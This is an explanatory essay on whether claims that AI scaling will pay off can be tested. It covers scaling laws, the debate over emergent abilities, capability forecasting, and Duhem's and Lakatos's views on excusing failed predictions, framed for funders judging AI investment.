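# Judging "keep scaling, it will pay off" arguments in AI strategy

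## What does "keep scaling, it will pay off" claim?

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a system mainly by making it larger and giving it more computing power and data. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have relied on it since about 2020, and their spending has grown as the models have. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total capital spending planned by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720-740 billion.

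Many people who defend spending on scaling grant that the returns look small beside the cost, but argue that more computing power will bring breakthroughs that can't be seen in today's results. A funder needs to know which returns they mean, because "returns" can refer to better predictions by the model, new abilities, usefulness at work, or profit, and these may not increase together.

### Loss, compute and scaling laws

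A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters to make the prediction slightly better. This is repeated an enormous number of times, and compute is the amount of calculation it takes. Engineers also measure how badly the model predicts text held back from training. This measure, the test loss, is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.25% on the correct token, and a loss of 3 to about 5%.

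A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates test loss to compute, data or model size. The best-known ones come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020), for which the team trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When data and model size grew together, loss fell as a small power of compute, so multiplying compute by a given factor cut loss by about the same percentage anywhere on the curve. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line. The team saw no bend in the line but noted that it must eventually flatten before loss reaches zero.

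The compute needed to halve the loss depends on the exponent. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.1, halving it takes m times the compute, where m^(−0.1) = 1/2, so m = 2^10 = 1,024. With an exponent of −0.35, m = 2^(1/0.35), or about 7. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) gives these exponents as the ends of the usual range, though elsewhere it puts the shallow end at −0.07, which raises m to about 20,000. Kaplan and colleagues measured roughly −0.05 for language models, which makes m = 2^20, or about a million. At constant prices, a laboratory that had spent $10 million would pay about $70 million to halve its loss with an exponent of −0.35, and about $10 billion with an exponent of −0.1.

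These sums understate the compute needed because they leave out the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the law as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is that floor. Only the excess above the floor follows the power law. If the loss is 3 and the floor is 1, halving the loss to 1.5 means cutting the excess from 2 to 0.5, a quarter of what it was. With an exponent of −0.1, that takes 4^10, or about a million, times the compute, compared with 1,024 times under the simple formula.

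The philosopher Toby Ord named the resulting puzzle in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. Company heads admire the scaling laws, yet in most fields an approach that needed a million times the input to halve the error would count as a failure. OpenAI used about 70 times more compute for GPT-3 than for GPT-2, and about 70 times more again for GPT-4. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, but they don't change the exponent. Ord argues that progress per year has been impressive, despite poor progress per dollar, because the laboratories started from a very low base and could multiply their costs by thousands while staying within what a large company can pay. The prize, perhaps the replacement of more than half of human labour, looked big enough to justify the spending.

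Part of the paradox comes from the choice of unit, I'd add on the critics' behalf as much as the enthusiasts'.

Ord treats halving the loss as doubling accuracy, but halving it from 6 to 3 raises the typical probability on the right token about twentyfold. Neither figure shows what the improvement is worth to anyone.

### Five links from money to profit

The argument that scaling will pay off depends on a chain of claims: money buys compute, compute lowers loss, lower loss brings abilities, abilities make useful products, and products make profit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, covered most of this chain in a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential".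 He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

"Disappointing" means something different at each link.

| Link | What has to hold | What a disappointment looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Money buys compute | Chips, power and buildings arrive on time at the expected price | Delays, shortages, dearer chips |
| Compute lowers loss | Test loss keeps falling along the fitted curve | The curve flattens early, or good data run out |
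| Lower loss brings abilities | Better prediction turns into new skills | Loss falls and the model does nothing new |
| Abilities make useful products | People get more or better work done | High test scores, little use |
| Products make profit | Customers pay more than the models cost to build and run | Many users, and cash still draining away |

Difficulty buying compute has no bearing on whether scaling works. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, as Fitzgerald notes. Earlier that year, it had warned that higher chip prices would add $25 billion to its costs, according to Xu's *美股科技巨头财报季留下的悬念*, a Chinese report on the July earnings season.

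The step from compute to loss has the best evidence. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. In the imagined debate in *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), the believer cites this prediction, and the sceptic replies that the scale-up the believer wants would need 100,000 times more data than is available. Bad data can also make a larger model worse. In *AI's Scale* (MacKenzie, 2026), the language researcher Lonneke van der Plas gives the example of Maltese. So much of the Maltese online is poor machine translation that a model trained on all of it does much worse than one trained on a careful selection.

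Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the claim about loss the weak scaling hypothesis and the claim about abilities the strong one, which is harder to pin down. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that loss predicted performance on particular tasks with a close linear fit in only 39% of cases. This is limited evidence against scaling, because abilities may still improve in the other 61%, in jumps or along a curve. But in those cases nobody can use the loss to predict when they will improve.

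A capable model may not be useful simply because it costs too much to run. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argued in June 2024 that capability no longer held back adoption, since developers were not building many applications that were already possible, partly because of cost. The falling prices Altman describes are relevant here. He said the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

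Altman's argument depends mostly on its claim about profit. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, each further unit of intelligence multiplies the cost by the same factor, so ever larger investments keep paying off only if the value multiplies by at least as much. Altman claims that it does by calling the growth in value "super-exponential", but he offers no measurement. Ord thinks it entirely possible that financial returns grow faster than spending, and adds that this would explain a market of a few firms, each investing as much as it can.

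All five links have to hold for the investment to pay off. If each had a 90% chance of holding given that the previous ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about 59%. The last link also affects the first, because profits from one generation of models can pay for the next. When profits fall short, outside investors have to make up the difference. If they stop investing, compute stops growing, even if loss and abilities were improving as forecast.

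### What counts as scaling now

The curves of 2020 describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Laboratories have since found two more ways to use compute. One is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts tasks with clear right answers, such as coding problems or mathematical proofs, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. The other is thinking time, the compute a model uses while it works out an answer. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it published a chart showing that scores on a hard high-school mathematics contest rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute and with the logarithm of thinking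 time.

Two months later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of "a new scaling law". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *A new AI scaling law shell game* that the old laws were supposed to predict performance from data, parameters and compute, and that the industry was now changing the subject. He has a point about the word, because once "scaling" covers all three uses of compute, a flattening curve in one of them no longer counts against it. But the newer kinds of scaling have produced results, and their charts track success on tasks directly, so they don't rely on the doubtful inference from lower loss to greater ability. Their reach is narrower, though, since checkable rewards need tasks with checkable answers.

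### "Not yet"

People who say "keep scaling" also claim that the links that look broken only need more time. They have a precedent in the field's history, which MacKenzie recounts. For decades neural networks did worse than rival methods and drew fierce criticism, notably from Marvin Minsky at MIT. Geoffrey Hinton, who kept working on them, recalled in 2019 that he and his colleagues had blamed their algorithms, but "it turned out it was mainly a question of scale". The proof came in 2012, when Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. It ran on two graphics chips in Krizhevsky's bedroom and made 40% fewer errors than the best conventional rival.

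Sutskever went on to co-found OpenAI. According to Altman, its founders held a "religious" level of belief that the gains from scale would not stop. The 2020 scaling laws supported that belief with data. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s.

So a shortage of compute can be the unrecognized cause of a poor result, as it was for decades in this case. But this is one success, picked out afterwards, and the experiment that settled it needed two graphics chips. Today's "not yet" claims cost far more to pursue and often have no date. Xu reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in July 2026 that cloud computing would probably become a trillion-dollar-a-year business for the company, but gave no deadline beyond "in the future".

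### Who holds which position

In May 2022, Nando de Freitas, then at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, made the boldest statement: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Altman's version is more careful and more commercial. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, told Patel in 2023 that he did not expect data to be the obstacle. Investors can act on these claims without believing them. MacKenzie suggests that many companies keep spending despite diminishing returns because they expect the winner to take the whole market, which would make even a slightly better model very valuable. Others hope that small improvements will eventually produce a qualitative change.

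Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Marcus replied to de Freitas in 2022 that scaling could fail because data or electricity runs short, or because some important tasks don't improve with size. As an example of such a task, he cited a test of understanding implied meaning, such as the reply "I wore gloves" to a question about fingerprints. The best model then scored 80.6%, and size barely helped most of the others. Narayanan and Kapoor see "virtually no chance" that scaling alone will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They argue that the scaling laws cover only next-word prediction and that a trend can stop without warning, as the growth of processor clock speeds did in the 2000s. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also denies that larger language models will reach human level, and has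 founded a company to build something else. Sutskever himself now says that the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that research has to lead again. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AGI needs one or two more big ideas.

Most of these people are disputing whether scale alone leads to AGI. A funder's question is usually narrower, such as whether the next data centre will pay for itself. Someone can agree with LeCun and still expect that it will, or expect AGI within a few years and doubt that the companies paying for it will be the ones to profit. Ord accepts that there has been progress but questions its cost.

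As of December 2026, AI abilities are ahead of most forecasts. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had guessed that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Profits are behind the spending. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning that they invested more than the cash their businesses brought in (Wang, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). The rating agency S&P expects the biggest builders to recover only by 2029.

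## Which versions of the claim could be shown wrong?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientific theories must be falsifiable. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan refutes it, but "There is a black swan somewhere" is not, because a search that finds none may have missed it. An unfalsifiable claim can still be true, but no disappointing result would ever give a funder who accepts it a reason to stop.

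"Keep scaling, it will pay off" can resemble "all swans are white", which one black swan would refute, or "a black swan exists", which no number of white swans would refute. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin group the weak scaling claim, about loss, with the first and place the strong one, about new abilities, closer to the second. They think the weak claim is testable but uninteresting, and the strong claim is interesting but untestable as people now state it.

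### The weak claim: a curve that could flatten

The weak claim fails if loss stops falling as compute grows. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also give a more exact version, with an exponent between −0.1 and −0.35. Read literally, that version has already failed for language models. Kaplan and colleagues measured a much shallower slope, and in a survey included in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all the studies that fitted a simple power law found similarly shallow slopes. Hardly anyone takes this as a refutation of scaling, because engineers need the trend measured on small models to hold for large ones, even if the slope is shallow.

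OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss was a version of the claim that could have been shown wrong. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of much smaller models, some trained with only a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the full training run began, it extrapolated the curve to predict the loss at the end of the run. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy". The test text was OpenAI's own internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and they learned of the forecast and the result at the same time.

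The Marin Community, an open project that trains language models in public, ran a stricter test with a family of models called Delphi, registering its forecast before the largest run finished. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page describing one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast of the final loss was off by 0.2% for a run about 300 times larger than any used to fit it.

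The quality of such a forecast depends on who draws the curve. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on the seven largest Delphi runs. The Delphi team's forecasts missed by 0.018 on average, which puts the typical probability on the correct token off by less than 2%. A standard formula that DeepMind published in 2022, fitted to the small runs, missed by 0.149, or about 16%. Someone who had relied on that formula might have announced that scaling was failing when the fault lay in the extrapolation. (When it is fair to blame such an auxiliary hypothesis is a question for the next section.)

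In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to break down before the point at which two of their equations, one for compute and one for data, contradict each other. That point is far beyond the sizes they studied. They couldn't say exactly where it lay, because small changes in the exponents move it a long way.

A flattening curve is also easy to confuse with an ordinary one, on which each further drop in loss takes more compute than the last. The blog post *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* therefore proposes using "diminishing returns" only for results worse than the known power laws predict. By that standard, a tenfold increase in spending that barely lowers the loss is no evidence against the weak claim, though it may be excellent evidence against the investment.

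Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak claim uninteresting, roughly because people care about test loss only if they think it tracks what a model can do. Otherwise, a bend in the curve would matter to few of them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin undersell the claim's practical value, though. Engineers use these regularities to choose between designs without paying for full-sized runs. At Meta, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling*, used small test runs to correctly rank the changes to a recommendation model that were large enough to matter. The method cut compute by 79–88% across two models. But even a forecast of loss accurate to within 0.2% doesn't show that anyone will want to buy the model.

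### Why nothing refutes the strong claim

The inference from lower loss to new abilities rests on what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis. A model can't memorise text it has never seen, so to predict such text well it has to find regularities that stand in for the raw data. Many researchers also suppose that the most compact regularities amount to a simulation of whatever produced the text. Ilya Sutskever has argued that predicting the next token well enough requires understanding the reality that produced it. If that is right, lower loss means a better internal model of the world, and new abilities should follow.

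Some evidence supports this. Language models trained on moves in the board game Othello form an internal representation of the board, which they use to choose moves. But the hypothesis doesn't predict which ability will come next, or how low the loss must go. If a larger model fails to show a new skill, a believer can answer that the skill needs an even larger model.

The definition of an emergent ability makes the claim even harder to test. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues counted an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find this too broad, since it would make every human skill emergent, including speech, which children acquire over years. They prefer Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues' criteria, that the ability appears sharply and that nobody could easily have predicted when. But if emergence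 requires unpredictability, a successful forecast can't confirm the strong claim, because any ability that someone forecasts correctly no longer counts as emergent.

They contrast this with cognitive science, where some researchers also describe abilities as emergent. Those researchers start from abilities people are known to have and try to explain how simple parts produce them, so rival explanations can fail. The strong scaling claim instead starts with a machine whose future abilities nobody has listed.

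Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also object to how machine intelligence is measured. Psychologists trust human intelligence tests partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests measure something in common. Commentators credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150 and Anthropic's Claude 3 with 100, but the models' results didn't show this correlation, so the two regard the scores as effectively meaningless. Testing whether great apes understand what others are thinking makes sense because cooperation and competition made that skill useful as apes evolved, but language models have no comparable history. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that, just as a missing thermometer doesn't make things less hot, poor tests don't prove that the machines lack intelligence.

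A funder can avoid much of this problem by forecasting whether a model will do a specific job. A company that wants its accounts reconciled, for example, can forecast whether a model will reconcile them, and it has much less reason than a psychologist to care whether a test measures "reasoning."

One proposed remedy is for researchers to register their predictions before the experiment, using a varied set of metrics, and to give a theory of why a model of a given size should have the ability in question. The variety of metrics matters because researchers dispute whether abilities really appear suddenly or only seem to under some metrics.

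### Sudden abilities, or a choice of metric?

Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. The survey *Emergence* (2025) counts more than 5,500 citations of their paper. Many readers took the paper as evidence that nobody can forecast models' abilities, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

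Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an arithmetic answer has ten tokens and scores 1 if all ten are right and 0 otherwise. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. When p rises from 50% to 80%, the average score rises from 0.1% to 11%, and at 95% it reaches 60%. Accuracy on each token can therefore improve steadily while the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

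"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using the arithmetic results of OpenAI's GPT models. The jumps disappeared when the paper replaced accuracy with token edit distance, which counts how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right. The paper also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a metric that would create them.

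Later work gives each side some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots performance against loss instead of model size, and on some tasks performance starts to improve only once loss falls below a threshold. This holds "regardless of the continuity of metrics", as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that occur together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, so the scoring can't have caused them. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) relays a more deflationary explanation, that larger models get predictably better at learning from examples in the prompt and at following instructions, and that many supposedly new abilities are by-products of this.

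Loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns individual skills suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each either learned or not, and that training picks up the most frequently used ones first. If the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then after the model has learned n skills, the remaining reducible loss is proportional to n^(−α), which is a power law. To check that this could happen, they trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, at its own scale, while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, prediction improved at several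 scales on most tokens, but jumped at a single scale on some.

The order in which models learn skills matters a great deal for the strong claim. If they learn them in order of how often the training text calls for them, someone could in principle predict which come next. The theory is tentative, though, and nobody has a list of skills in that order for real models. A buyer may care about a jump in scores even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that strict scoring causes it, because an invoice with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong. The model becomes useful when the strict score rises, and the smooth measure may give advance warning.

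### Naming an ability, a level and a date

Researchers have begun to make the forecasts that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin asked for two years ago. One example uses the Delphi models, which scored close to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, until their training compute reached about 10^22 operations. Their scores below that point gave no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) got around this by giving the models varying amounts of help, either revealing part of a worked solution or letting a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Even weak models then got some answers right, and their accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. More help had much the same effect as a larger model.

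One team fitted a single curve to model size and help together, then used it to predict how a large model would score without help. From models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as many to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. However, the forecasts were for models that already existed. The method also needs problems with known solutions, so it can't forecast an ability nobody has thought to test.

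In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random starting point, and recorded when each learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. An internal component that attends to the previous token always formed first, about 975 training steps ahead, or roughly 15% of the run. He fixed a rule in advance for forecasting the ability from this component and tried it on two new set-ups, where the ability arrived within the predicted interval in 19 of 20 runs. When he tested the rule on an artificial language in which the same component was useful for something else, it wrongly predicted the ability in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. A rule combining two signals gave no false alarms, but designing it required understanding the mechanism.

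The strong claim can be tested, but only after it is rewritten as a specific prediction, such as "A model trained with 10^23 operations will solve about 26% of these problems." No result could show that "Larger models will gain important new abilities" is wrong. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin were right about the version they examined, and the new work follows their advice more than it refutes them.

Most public forecasts between 2024 and 2026 gave a date but no amount of compute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes a forecast based on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The evaluation group METR found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Agents would manage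 week-long projects by the late 2020s if that pace continued, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration continued. This forecast could be shown wrong because it specifies an ability, a level and a date.

A forecast that gives a deadline but not the compute tests progress in AI as a whole and provides little evidence about scaling in particular. Better algorithms or better post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can meet the deadline with no more compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift performance substantially without any change in the compute used for pre-training. A forecast meant to test scaling has to give the compute as well, as van Adrichem and colleagues did.

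### What would count against each link

Each link in the chain from money to profit can be paired with one observation that would show it wrong. The numbers are illustrative, and a funder should set their own before the results arrive.

| Link | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Money buys compute | Spending rises for two years while the compute in the largest training runs stays level |
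| Compute lowers loss | Two successive runs, each ten times larger than the last, end with loss above the range forecast beforehand |
| Lower loss brings abilities | Loss falls as forecast over a tenfold increase in compute, and scores on unpublished, unfamiliar tasks don't rise |
| Abilities make useful products | In timed trials, people with the new model finish no more work than people with the old one |
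| Products make profit | Two years after release, a generation of models has earned less than it cost to develop and run |

The tasks in the third row have to be unpublished because models may have been trained on published ones. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. They would test whether gains from training runs costing $10 billion or more carry over to new kinds of problem. They point out that both sides expect ordinary benchmark scores to keep rising, so a rise would not show which side is right.

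Measuring time matters in the fourth row because people misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools than without them, but believed they had been 20% faster. That result concerns early-2025 tools and may not hold for current ones, but it shows why a survey of satisfied users can't replace measured times.

Sceptics' claims also need to be specific enough to test. "Scaling has broken down" may mean that the loss curve has bent, or that loss is still falling but models are no better at real tasks. It may mean that models are improving too slowly to justify the money over other uses, even with cleaner or synthetic data. In its broadest form, it means that no kind of model gains from more compute, whether a plain text predictor, a reasoning model or an agent. It may also be a prediction that nothing companies can build in the next two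 or three years will impress investors enough to pay for a $100 billion cluster of chips. A bent loss curve in pre-training would leave room for gains from newer uses of compute, but if no kind of model improved with more compute, that would come close to refuting scaling.

Some sceptical claims, such as the view that scaling *alone* will never produce AGI, are as hard to refute as the strong scaling claim. Every leading model combines more compute with new methods, so a defender of this view could credit the methods for anything a future system can do. To make the view testable, the defender would have to say in advance which improvements count as scaling and name a task that larger models will still fail in a given year.

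### Rewriting a promise

"The next generation will justify the spending" is hard to show wrong because it leaves open which models count as the next generation, whose spending is meant, what would justify it and when to check. A laboratory could defend the claim after almost any result, by pointing to benchmark scores if sales were poor or to sales if the scores were poor.

A funder who cares about profit could ask the laboratory to sign this instead:

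> By 31 December 2028, the models we release in 2027 will have brought in more revenue than they cost to develop and run, according to our audited accounts. At least one of them will have used five times the training compute of any model we released in 2026. We put the probability at 70%.

The costs should include research salaries, failed training runs and wear on the chips, or the laboratory could meet the target by moving expenses elsewhere. The sentence about compute is needed because a company can turn a profit by training smaller models, which would give the funder no evidence about scaling. If the chips arrive late and the compute target is missed, the funder also learns which step of the argument failed.

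Making a claim precise enough to test can change what it claims. Sarma and colleagues observe that prediction markets have to replace "AGI" with something a judge can verify, and that the replacement is usually narrower and easier to reach. The same can happen to the claim that scaling will pay off. A model might earn back its cost through advertising, but perhaps that isn't the return that persuaded the funder to invest. A funder who is paying for new abilities should ask for a forecast about those abilities, for example that by mid-2028 a model with ten times the training compute of the present best will finish, unaided, half of 100 unpublished software projects that would each take an engineer a month.

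The forecast should also include a probability. A laboratory that gives its forecasts a 70% chance of being right expects to miss three times in ten, so one miss should lower the funder's confidence but not eliminate it. A laboratory that won't give a probability can call any outcome consistent with what it expected.

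## When is an excuse for a missed result fair?

Suppose a laboratory forecasts that its next model will solve 26% of a set of problems, and the model solves 12%. Perhaps more compute doesn't bring the ability, but the forecast also assumed that the training run had no serious bugs, that the new data were as good as the old, that the grading program recognised correct answers, and that a curve fitted to small models would hold for a large one. If any of these assumptions was wrong, the forecast could fail even if more compute does bring the ability. Such assumptions are called auxiliary hypotheses. A laboratory that misses a target can nearly always find one to blame, and sometimes it will be right.

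### Duhem's problem

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, pointed out in the early 1900s that tests of physical theories all have this difficulty, because a theory doesn't predict observations on its own. Newton's laws say nothing about where Mars will be tonight until an astronomer adds the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. If T is the theory and A₁, A₂ and so on are the auxiliary hypotheses, a failed prediction supports only this argument:

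> If T, A₁, A₂, … are all true, we will observe O.
> We don't observe O.
> So at least one of T, A₁, A₂, … is false.

The laboratory in the example has one main claim and four auxiliary hypotheses. Any of 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations of false assumptions could explain the miss, and the main claim is true in 15 of them. Someone who had assigned each assumption a probability beforehand could calculate how likely each is to be false given the miss, but the failed prediction doesn't supply the starting probabilities.

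In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the laws and blamed the assumption that all the planets were known. Each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had predicted. Mercury also strayed slightly, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but decades of searching turned up nothing. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without one.

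Le Verrier defended Newton's theory of gravity twice by proposing an unseen planet, and he was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury. Both excuses seem to me to have been fair at the time, since each gave observers a place to look.

### Lakatos's research programmes

Popper thought it was wrong to rescue a refuted theory by inventing an assumption for that purpose. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, his colleague at the London School of Economics, thought this was too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos believed astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory, even though it couldn't fully explain Mercury's orbit, until Einstein offered a better one. But he also wanted a way to tell such persistence from stubbornness.

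Lakatos's answer, collected in *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1978), was to judge a series of theories over time. He called such a series a research programme. Its hard core is the set of claims researchers have decided not to give up, such as Newton's laws. When a prediction fails, they blame the auxiliary hypotheses around the core, called the protective belt, which they can change or replace. The programme also has a plan for developing the belt, called the positive heuristic.

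Newton had such a plan. He began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed point-like sun. His own third law ruled this out, so he let both bodies move round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with balls, set the balls spinning, allowed the planets to pull on one another, and finally made them bulge. He knew that the early models were false and roughly how he would replace them. When one of them did not match observations, he could point to a simplification he already intended to remove.

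Lakatos called a programme theoretically progressive if each new version predicts something that earlier versions did not, and empirically progressive if some of these new predictions come true. A programme that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other is degenerating. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after Halley's death. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism, which had predicted that workers would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrial country. When neither happened, Marxists explained each failure, but in his view their explanations predicted nothing new that came true.

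Under this test, every change has to add a new prediction, but confirmation needs to come only "every now and then". An excuse that adds no prediction therefore fails immediately, while one that adds a bold prediction can pass for a long time before anyone knows whether it is right.

Lakatos first counted a fact as new only if nobody had known or expected it. That would have denied Einstein any credit for explaining Mercury's odd orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades. His colleague Elie Zahar suggested also counting a known fact if the hard core had not been devised to explain it, and Lakatos agreed. On this view, a laboratory earns no credit for explaining the disappointing score that prompted its excuse, but it might if the same excuse also explained an old puzzle that nobody had in mind.

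Lakatos thought scientists need not abandon even a degenerating programme until a rival explains its past successes and predicts more. He also wanted them to shelter young programmes from powerful rivals for a while. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, seemed to lag behind its rival for decades before it explained, in 1905, why tiny particles jitter in water. A funder can't wait for a rival theory in the same way, because the money always has other uses.

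### Three kinds of ad hoc change

Lakatos distinguished three ways in which a change to the protective belt can be ad hoc.

| Lakatos's label | What is wrong with the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc₁ | It predicts nothing new | Followers of Descartes redescribed Newton's gravity as a hidden mechanism of pushes, without predicting any new fact |
| Ad hoc₂ | It makes new predictions, but none of them comes true | Physicists proposed that objects shrink as they move through the ether, the supposed medium of light, to explain why experiments couldn't detect the motion |
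| Ad hoc₃ | It does not come from the programme's plan, even if it fits the data | Max Planck's 1900 formula for radiation from hot bodies matched the measurements before he had a theory to explain it |

People who call an excuse ad hoc usually mean that it has added no successful prediction, which covers ad hoc₁ and ad hoc₂. Ad hoc₃ applies when people patch each failure with an unrelated guess. If they make twenty guesses, each with a one-in-ten chance of being right, they can expect about two successes, which would be little evidence about the core.

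An ad hoc change can still be true. When a formula for the light emitted by simple molecules failed, followers of the physicist Niels Bohr replaced the term m² with m(m + 1). This fitted the data, but Lakatos called it "sadly ad hoc". Quantum mechanics later produced the same expression from its basic equations. Until then, Bohr's followers had the right formula without a good reason to believe it, which is a weak basis for requesting funding.

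### Prout's whole numbers

Lakatos's favourite example of a refuted idea that deserved patience is William Prout's 1815 claim that the atomic weights of all pure elements were whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Measurements disagreed, most famously for chlorine, at about 35.5. Prout's defenders blamed impure samples and overturned one accepted purification method after another, but chlorine stayed at 35.5. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation. Jean Marignac replied that he trusted Stas's measurements, but that imperfect methods might still explain the discrepancy.

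The measurements did turn out to depend on the false assumption that a chemically purified element contains only one kind of atom. Ernest Rutherford's school gave up this assumption after 1910. Two forms of an element, now called isotopes, can behave alike in chemical reactions but differ in weight. Natural chlorine contains about three atoms of weight 35 for every one of weight 37, so its average weight is (3 × 35 + 37) / 4 = 35.5. The weights of the isotopes are only close to whole numbers, so Prout was approximately right. Frederick Soddy, who helped work this out, compared the chemists' careful measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

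Lakatos concluded that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. I doubt a funder should agree. The defenders were right that the samples were mixtures, but their remedy, better chemistry, could never have separated them. In 1886 William Crookes correctly suggested that some atomic weights were averages, but the theories he built on this idea failed. The solution eventually came from a different programme, research into the structure of the atom. A patron who had paid for purification throughout would have got better chemistry but learned the answer from somebody else's work.

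Lakatos also chose this case knowing how it ended, and he admits in a footnote that his account is tidier than the actual history. Prout himself denied that there were any exceptions and claimed that chlorine weighed exactly 36.

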